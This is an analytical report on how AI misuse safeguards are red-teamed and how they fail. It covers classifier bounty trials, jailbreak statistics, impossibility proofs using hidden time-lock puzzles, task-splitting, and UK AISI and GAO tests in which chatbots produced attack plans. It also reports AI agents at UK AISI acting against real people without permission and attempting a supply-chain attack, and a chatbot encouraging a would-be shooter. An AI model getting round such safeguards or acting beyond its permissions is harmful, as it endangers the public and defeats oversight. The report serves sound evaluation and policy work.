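In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to break its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and sent more than 300,000 chat messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. An automated grader scored their answers, whereas a real attacker might have to try a recipe to learn whether it works. Anthropic also left the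 classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have patched them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

Later testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the answer. To address these, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. To limit computation, they put a probe in front of it, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier tend to overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, which reduces a common problem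 in defence in depth, where several layers miss the same attack. The system adds roughly 1% to computation.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems while developing this one. Attackers again had eight weapons questions, and the top prize rose to as much as $35,000. An answer was again good enough if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, but this time language models graded the answers. A technique counted as "high-risk" if it got good enough answers to at least six of the questions, and as universal if it got them for all eight.

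| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk techniques | Universal techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, with two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version had a serious weakness. After about 30 hours, someone found a technique that worked on most of the eight questions. The claim that nobody broke it holds only if a successful technique must work on all eight.

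### What "none found" proves

If every attempt independently has the same small chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still reasonably compatible with n failures, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound, is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 198,000 attempts, it is roughly 0.0015%, or one attempt in 66,000.

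That is a small number, but a popular chatbot handles a great many requests. An attacker needs only one success, and if the true rate equaled the bound, a million attempts would produce about 15.

The trial also gives weaker evidence of improvement than the table suggests. The first design had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, with about a one in three chance of none, so a final version no better than the first could easily have had the same clean result. The count of high-risk techniques is a little more informative. At the first design's rate, attackers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version is probably better, especially since the later attackers had larger rewards and more guidance, but these counts alone don't establish by how much.

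The bound assumes that the attempts were independent, and they weren't. An attacker usually tries many variations on one idea, and if the idea can't work, all the variations fail. If the 198,000 queries contained only 2,000 distinct ideas, the bound would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is about a hundred times weaker. Nobody knows the actual number of distinct ideas. Attackers also learn as they go, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their early ones. This is probably part of why the safeguard in the public demonstration held for five days and then failed four times in the next two days.

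The 3/n bound also covers only attackers like those in the trial. Bounty hunters sent the two-stage system in the table 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0005%. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote, however, that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound was calculated correctly, but it didn't cover those experts, and it wouldn't cover an intelligence agency or anyone using tools that didn't exist during the trial. CNAS reports that new automated search methods, which appeared soon after the January result, have made bypasses easier to find.

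In some ways, real attackers face a harder task than the trial's participants, since they have no official grading rubric and can lose their accounts. The trial is decent evidence that breaking the final version takes a skilled person a long time, but it can't rule out that somebody will break it.

### Why no filter can be perfect

CNAS makes the simplest theoretical argument, which is that no boundary learned from examples is right everywhere. This applies to any learned filter that still lets useful requests through, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors there are or how long it takes to find one. Better training data can make errors rarer, and CNAS itself treats Anthropic's January result as evidence that developers can make bypasses very hard to find.

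Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that a filter weaker than the model it guards can be bypassed using a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. A harmful request can be locked in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to open but the filter does not.

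A filter could reject every prompt that visibly contains a puzzle, so the proof also has to hide the puzzle. Writing involves many arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good words to use. The construction uses those choices to encode the puzzle, so the finished prompt reads like an ordinary one. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, takes the time needed to solve it, and follows the instruction inside. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell this prompt from a harmless one.

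The proof has three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which is fairly standard to assume in cryptography. The filter must be much faster than the model, which is realistic, since developers want filters to use little computation. Finally, the model must decode such messages. This is the least realistic assumption, because Ball and colleagues prove only that such a model can exist, and they built theirs for the purpose. They concede that it behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which someone stole over $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

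Anthropic's classifiers also check the answer, so they might catch a plain-language reply from a model that had solved the puzzle. Ball and colleagues separately prove that in some cases even a filter with more computing time than the model cannot tell harmful outputs from safe ones. This result requires a setting where harm is difficult to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Instructions for making a nerve agent seem closer to the easy case, at least if the model hasn't disguised them. The proofs also cover only filters that have no access to the model's internal workings while it is in use. Anthropic's probe has that access, so the proofs don't apply to it directly, but the probe isn't guaranteed to be right either.

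Splitting a harmful job into harmless parts, the weakness the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, requires no cryptography, and criminals already do it. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that analysts at Talos, a security research group, found it in attackers' prompt logs. The method works only if the filter judges each part separately and the attacker can put the parts back together. Monitoring across conversations can undermine the first condition. The second limits who benefits, because an attacker needs some expertise to know which parts to ask for and to notice when one is wrong.

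Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks partly because Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about non-experts, who would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't check the answers. A safeguard that an expert can get around by splitting a request into careful partial questions may still stop a novice, although the novice might get another AI model to split the request. The safeguard is less useful against an expert who wants to work faster.

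Even if these arguments are right, developers can still make attacks slow and expensive. Evading a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions right, but only 32% when they disguised the exchange with one known technique and 49% with another. The loss varied a lot, so attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

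### How much models differ

If safeguards can only raise the attacker's cost, it matters how much they raise it. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated this in dollars for four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers collected 67 basic attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations plus 500 chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

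Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The experts' combinations brought the totals to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for those two models at an estimated $14,000 or more.

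The $14,000 figure, like the 3/n bound, is inferred from failed attacks, so it applies only to someone who attacks the way FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. UK AISI's testers, who were free to adapt, got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking within hours. The low figures are more reliable because the testers actually found those jailbreaks, and they mean that an attacker who fails against one model can switch to another for the price of a restaurant meal.

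Robustness also varies by subject within the same model. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5's counts in the other four areas were about the same or higher. xAI appears to have fixed one area at a time, although Timm and colleagues don't say what it changed.

Cisco, the network equipment company, found a similarly wide spread in tests of 15 commercial models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-prompt attacks with attacks over a conversation, in which the attacker can rephrase a refused request or work up to it gradually. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

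| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning turned off and on. Reasoning makes the model work through a problem before it answers, and turning it on halved attackers' success rate in conversations. A business that buys access to a model may not know that a setting like this affects safety. The table also shows that a single-prompt score can mislead. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the first column, but attackers succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 in the second.

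These rates don't measure access to weapons information. Cisco's team chose many of its prompts because they were likely to succeed, and the single-prompt set includes profanity and hate speech. The two sets also seem to have covered different subjects, so persistence may not explain the whole gap between the columns. That might partly explain why Nova 2 Lite did better in conversations. Cisco also tested the underlying models without the content filters that a finished product might add. The 11.16% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is compatible with Anthropic's report of no universal jailbreak, because Anthropic's trial covered only weapons questions and had the classifiers switched on.

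Press coverage has blurred the difference between Cisco's general test and its findings on biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a range of 8% to 88%, figures that match the general test. It also reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. This is more worrying than a high score for profanity, but the article doesn't say how useful the information would have been to someone trying to make a weapon.

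### What a stricter filter costs

Making a filter stricter can block many harmless requests, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

Reducing the false positive rate would change this ratio a lot, while catching the last harmful request as well would barely change it. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's final version flagged 0.05% of requests, which in the example would mean about 500 harmless requests blocked per million. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had reported for the original classifiers. That comparison is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design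 flagged only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems flagged slightly less than the final one.

Even a 0.05% false positive rate could heavily burden one profession. If 5,000 of the million requests came from biologists and all 500 false positives fell on them, they would lose one request in ten. Something like this may well happen, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did.

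Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web. The same article describes the opposite error at OpenAI, where hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts, but a stricter filter might have stopped some of those answers.

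Security workers have had the same problem with Fable 5, and the classifier that settled the June dispute made it worse. Anthropic had already called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" in its launch announcement.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker help that was not available anywhere else, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Blocked biology questions, like blocked cyber requests, went to a weaker Claude model instead of being refused, which was probably good enough for someone asking about a blood test.

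In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, so much of the original blocking was avoidable with a few more weeks of work. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no figure for how many it misses or how long it withstands an attack. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has a separate programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

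## How Britain's AI Security Institute tests safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacks the safeguards of several developers, often before release, and reports what it finds so that the developers can fix the weaknesses. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the rules for the trials of its own classifiers and paid the people who attacked them. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. In April 2026, it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work.

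### What developers should show

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published principles for testing safeguards against misuse. They are advice for developers and set out five steps.

The developer starts by writing down what its safeguards must prevent. Company policies usually put the duty on the user, who must not use the model for cyberattacks. The institute wants the developer to restate this as its own duty to have safeguards that prevent users from carrying out such attacks. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Otherwise it can later dismiss almost any bypass as the work of someone unusually skilled.

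The developer then lists its safeguards, which should include measures that block harmful answers, measures that keep dangerous people off the system, and maintenance to keep both up to date. Next, the developer collects evidence that the safeguards work, from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or check the developer's own. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular retesting, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks after a model is released.

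Finally, the developer decides whether all this is good enough and writes down why. The institute suggests showing the reasoning to outside critics and publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

The company therefore makes the final decision. The institute never meant its evaluations to certify a model as safe or unsafe, according to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* tries to connect test results to release decisions through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

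### How a test works

The institute's red-teamers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policies forbid, but they often see much more than a real attacker would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute's testers had the exact wording of the policy while attacking that model, and could see the reasoning of the AI monitor that enforced it and the classifiers' results in real time. This partial view of a system's inner workings is called grey-box access. An ordinary attacker whose request fails has to guess which safeguard blocked it and why.

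UK AISI concentrates on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks because, it explained in 2024, the harm in these areas could be particularly large. The developer sometimes supplies the harmful requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. This avoids arguments about whether the requests break the company's rules, which had been a problem with the public test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. But it also lets the company choose what the testers ask for. This hardly matters when the testers get the model to comply with every request. If they had failed with GPT-5.5, however, the result would have provided little evidence about harmful requests that OpenAI had left out.

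The testers judge an attack by how many forbidden requests it gets the model to answer, and by whether the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising a request can make a model's answers much worse, so an attack might get past every filter and still produce nothing useful. In cybersecurity, testers can check for this by running the jailbroken model on public hacking benchmarks to see whether its score drops.

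Answers about biology are harder to check because the final proof that a protocol works is a laboratory experiment. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its main comparison of attack times in biology records only whether the model complied, not whether the information was right or whether a novice could have used it.

Testers spend hours or days on the attacks, partly because the developer has a launch date. UK AISI had only a short time to test Fable 5, for example. When the testers find a jailbreak, they report it to the developer, which tries to reproduce and block it. The testers then attack the repaired version. Davies says the institute has gone through this process with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers.

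### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.5 test covered only cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request the company had provided. It also worked when the model was using tools over many turns. This result was more serious than the institute's interim result for Fable 5, where the testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task.

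After UK AISI broke the system in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. It then gave the institute a version with a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says other outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had found. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't replace a retest by UK AISI.

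UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak UK AISI had reported. UK AISI still expected more testing to find similar ones.

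OpenAI's own tests had looked much more reassuring. The company used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, using the best jailbreak found, almost the same as the 83.6% it scored without one. The early safeguards reduced the score with the jailbreak to 10.0%, and further repairs reduced it to zero.

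But the zero applies only to one attack, which OpenAI already knew about and had fixed its safeguards to stop. UK AISI's experts kept finding others. They had privileged access, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, but a developer can clearly block its own best attack completely and still be vulnerable to someone else's.

OpenAI also tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk conversations in biology but only 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. UK AISI has found the same imbalance in its attacks, and suggests that a harm with fewer legitimate uses is easier to block without disrupting ordinary users. OpenAI made the filter stricter, and says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It admits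 that the stricter filter can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. The institute had also broken every earlier system, and a rule against releasing any system with a universal jailbreak would have blocked them all, so the release wasn't necessarily reckless. OpenAI argues that an attacker must complete a chain of steps to do severe harm, and that other safeguards can interrupt it. UK AISI's result undermines part of this argument because its jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks. The result doesn't show whether OpenAI would have detected and closed a real attacker's account in time.

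In October 2026, AISI published a result on a different kind of safeguard, leaving dangerous data out of a model's training. It tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but further training might restore the removed abilities.

### What expert hours measure

UK AISI often reports how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. The main published figures cover different harms:

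| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later system, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One unnamed model, reported in 2025 | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
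| GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | Cyber misuse | Often within hours, in every round |

In its announcement of the 2025 figures, the UK government described the change from minutes to hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the figure compares two systems on one type of harm. The institute says progress was much more limited for some developers and for harms other than biological misuse. It also found that the model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

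Luck also affects these figures. Suppose a tester attacks two equally strong safeguards once each and is equally likely to succeed in any given minute. The chance that one safeguard takes at least r times as long to break as the other is 2/(r + 1). That chance is two-thirds for a ratio of two, 18% for a ratio of ten, and just under 5% for a ratio of 42, which is seven hours against ten minutes. Real testers learn as they work, so the model is crude, but it suggests that a difference of an hour or two is only weak evidence that one safeguard is stronger.

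The time also depends on who is attacking. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Inside information and experience with a particular developer's products both make the work faster. OpenAI says the private red-teamers it hires build up knowledge of its models and safeguards over many launches. If the same is true of UK AISI's staff, they might break a new model faster than the last one even if its safeguards were a little better.

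Attack tools are improving too. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against well-defended systems. CNAS cites the GPT-5.5 result as an example of what such tools have made easier. That may be right, although OpenAI describes the attack only as six hours of expert red-teaming. Expert hours can also understate the work involved when such a tool is used, because the computer may keep searching after the expert stops.

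The hours needed to find a bypass also don't measure how far it might spread, which CNAS treats as a separate question called diffusion. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to develop may take the next person a minute to copy if somebody posts it online. The ten-minute result in the table relied on a public weakness, so it excludes the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness. A method that only a specialist team can use is less dangerous than text that anyone can paste, even if both took the same time to find.

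Davies, who works on these tests, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the institute is looking for better ones. He still uses it to compare models, with good reason. If the same team attacks two systems with the same tools and access, at about the same time and on the same type of request, its skill affects both results, so the times show which system is harder to break, though they don't predict how long a criminal would need.

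The attack that took five hours and the one that took ten minutes were on the same model, so the model's general intelligence probably doesn't explain the large gap. Davies attributes it to the company's investment in protecting against biological misuse. Data from a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan support him. Differences in the models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, so a developer can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is smarter.

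GPT-5.5's six hours and the seven hours in the biological test are much less comparable, because they concern different harms and the institute had developed new attack methods in between. UK AISI had published no second trends report by late October 2026, so there is no later pair of biological tests to show whether the improvement continued.

Seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert, which is not much of an obstacle for a government or a well-funded criminal group. UK AISI argues that stronger safeguards are useful even if they eventually fail, because they cause delay. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so dangerous abilities will probably spread to models with weaker protection. Good safeguards on the leading models can give defenders time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". The delay helps only if it lasts long enough for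 defenders to use it, and there is no obvious way to convert hours of red-teaming into months of preparation.

### Access depends on permission

UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. Developers have good reason to cooperate, because skilled attackers tell them what is wrong with their safeguards. But the institute can't demand access to a model, insist on a retest or delay a launch until a fix works. After the configuration problem with GPT-5.5, OpenAI said only that it remained committed to working with the institute.

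techUK reported in 2024 that the institute would publish only selected findings and keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This is reasonable, because a full description of a jailbreak would help people use it. But the trends report also leaves out the names of the systems it compares, so a hospital choosing between two models can't tell whether either is the one that testers jailbroke in ten minutes. OpenAI, however, published the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results in its own system cards, including the unflattering ones.

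On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the article appeared.

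A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their release earlier that summer, but the official's statement could still be true if American testers had gone first each time. When testers take turns on a short schedule, the American review may finish after the launch, and the British testers then lose their chance to find a jailbreak before the public can use it.

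The official's stated reason was unrelated to the quality of the institute's work. A 2026 incident was a possible security reason for caution, though it does not appear in any of the reported American explanations. During a routine cyber test, AI agents at UK AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute disclosed this itself and later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). On 1 October it described changes it had made to the security of its tests and said that work remained.

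Kelly writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The earlier model may have been Fable 5.1, whose system card is dated 1 September. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 had separate sections on UK AISI's tests. The contents list for the Fable 5.1 card has no such section, though that doesn't prove that anyone refused access. The institute did still publish an evaluation of another new American model, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. It tested whether the model would carry out unauthorised attacks of its own in simulations, but did not test its safeguards against misuse.

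## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without asking for the developer permission that UK AISI needs to test a model. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and sought help planning an attack in the United States. The safeguards on all four reacted, but the investigators got around them, and all four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged workable. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

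### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It used usage statistics to pick the four most popular generative AI platforms as of April 2026, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO reports the results for each platform only under a randomly assigned letter from A to D. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment once per platform and GAO removed details of the models from the report to prevent misuse.

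The safeguards' responses included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common bypassing techniques. Every platform produced its plan in under 12 hours, although GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO then checked whether the plans would work by asking experts which parts it could safely test, doing its own research and visiting some of the places involved. According to ABC News, it also consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that the site visits showed one chatbot had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked an obstacle. GAO still concluded that all four had given enough information to plan and carry out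 an attack. That conclusion is an expert judgement about the parts GAO could check safely, and a beginner might fail even with sound instructions.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said that the safeguards "failed", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage. In GAO's written report, the safeguards reacted and investigators then circumvented them. Both descriptions are accurate. The systems evidently detected a problem, which might have deterred a less determined user, but they didn't keep the plan from the investigators. GAO's summary doesn't specify which platforms suspended accounts or when.

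### What one test per platform can show

One successful bypass is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, so GAO's tests show that in spring 2026 a persistent person with public access and well-known techniques could get past the protections on each of the four most popular chatbots in less than a day. Few specialists would have doubted this, but GAO used no inside information, while many of the bypasses that UK AISI found required experts who had it.

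The tests are much less informative about how often such an attempt would work. If each platform has its own chance of giving way in a session like GAO's, and the sessions are independent, the chance that all four give way is the product of the four chances. For that product to reach 5%, the usual cut-off in statistics, the four chances must average at least 47%, because 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05. So the platforms, as a group, were probably not very hard to get past. But any one of them could have had a chance as low as 5% if the other three were nearly certain to give way. GAO warns that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot.

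Nobody can rank the four companies from these results, and publishing their names wouldn't help much. All four got the same overall result. Each faced only one of the two scenarios, so any difference in the quality of their plans might have come from the subject rather than the chatbot. Testing every chatbot several times on both scenarios would have separated the effect of the subject from that of the chatbot.

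For the same reason, the tests don't show how many other requests each bypass would have worked for. They are also consistent with Anthropic's success in defending its classifiers against bounty hunters, since those trials didn't cover conventional bombs or attacks on the grid, which may have had weaker protection. UK AISI had found a single model that was better protected on some subjects than on others.

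GAO's 12-hour figure is also not directly comparable to the six hours that UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI's testers were looking for one technique that worked on every malicious cyber request they had, while GAO's investigators needed only one finished plan and took at most 12 hours to get it.

### Hours instead of weeks or months

GAO concedes in the web summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information in the plans "wasn't new". It is concerned that the chatbots assembled this information into workable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". The uplift GAO claims is therefore a saving of time and effort.

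Saving an attacker time could be dangerous. Someone planning an attack without AI has to find scattered sources, decide which to trust and fit the information together for a particular place. A chatbot can do much of this in one conversation and fill gaps in the user's knowledge. The slower process may also give the public some protection, because a person who needs months has more time to lose interest or attract attention.

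Measuring the time saved would require comparing people who use chatbots with similar people who use a search engine. Researchers could give both groups the same assignment and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. UK AISI's figure for virus-recovery protocols came from a comparison with people who had only the internet. GAO's summary of its method covers the choice of scenarios, the prompts, the interviews and the checks on viability, but mentions no search-engine group. So "weeks or months" is probably an estimate, unlike the 12 hours, which was measured. It could be a good estimate, since GAO consulted people who know the subject.

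The "12 hours" and the "weeks or months" may also cover different work. The 12 hours cover only the time a chatbot took to generate a plan. GAO then had to check the plan through research, site visits and expert interviews, which exposed errors by the chatbots. A real attacker would have to do some of the same checking or risk acting on a mistake. If the "weeks or months" include such checks, the comparison exaggerates the time a chatbot saves. The investigators were also professionals, who may be quicker than a novice to notice what is missing from an answer and ask for it.

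### Testing without the developer's knowledge

GAO describes the work as going undercover. The main advantage is that investigators test the same product the public uses, with whatever refusals, filters and account checks the company runs that day. The company can't prepare for the test or supply a special version. Government institutes usually work with the company instead. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models with no guardrails. With that access, testers can find out which layer of safeguards failed, but they may be attacking a version that no customer uses.

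Covert testers see only what appears on the screen. If a request fails, they can't be sure which safeguard stopped it, and if it succeeds, they can't tell whether a monitor has flagged the conversation for someone to read later. They also can't measure how much the bypass reduced the quality of the answers, because they have no version without safeguards to compare them with.

Secrecy also makes the problem harder to fix, because a developer will struggle to block a bypass it can't reproduce. In a letter printed with GAO's report, Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Both statements could be true if GAO shared its conclusions without the full conversations,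 though neither news report confirms this.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it was working to make each release safer.

Google's point about age is fair, since seven months passed between April and the report's release, and the Claude model GAO tested predated Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June. But newer safeguards may still be inadequate, and UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that summer. Only another covert test could show whether the improvements would stop someone using the same common techniques.

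### Why Claude did well in an earlier test

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test in which Claude performed best of ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the others as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, with accounts in the United States and Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. They used 18 scenarios and gradually steered the conversations from grievance and distress towards violence, according to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*.

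Eight of the ten chatbots helped the would-be attacker in more than half of their responses. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports the highest rates as 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. My AI and Claude refused more often than they helped. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. DeepSeek told one would-be attacker "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to CCDH's summary, which beSpacific reposted as *Killer Apps*.

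If the responses were spread evenly, each chatbot gave about 70. The sampling error on a figure like 76% would then be about ten percentage points either way, and perhaps more, because many of the responses came from similar scenarios. That margin is too wide to rank two chatbots with similar scores, but the difference between Claude and Perplexity is far too large to be due to chance. This test can support a rough ranking, which GAO's tests cannot.

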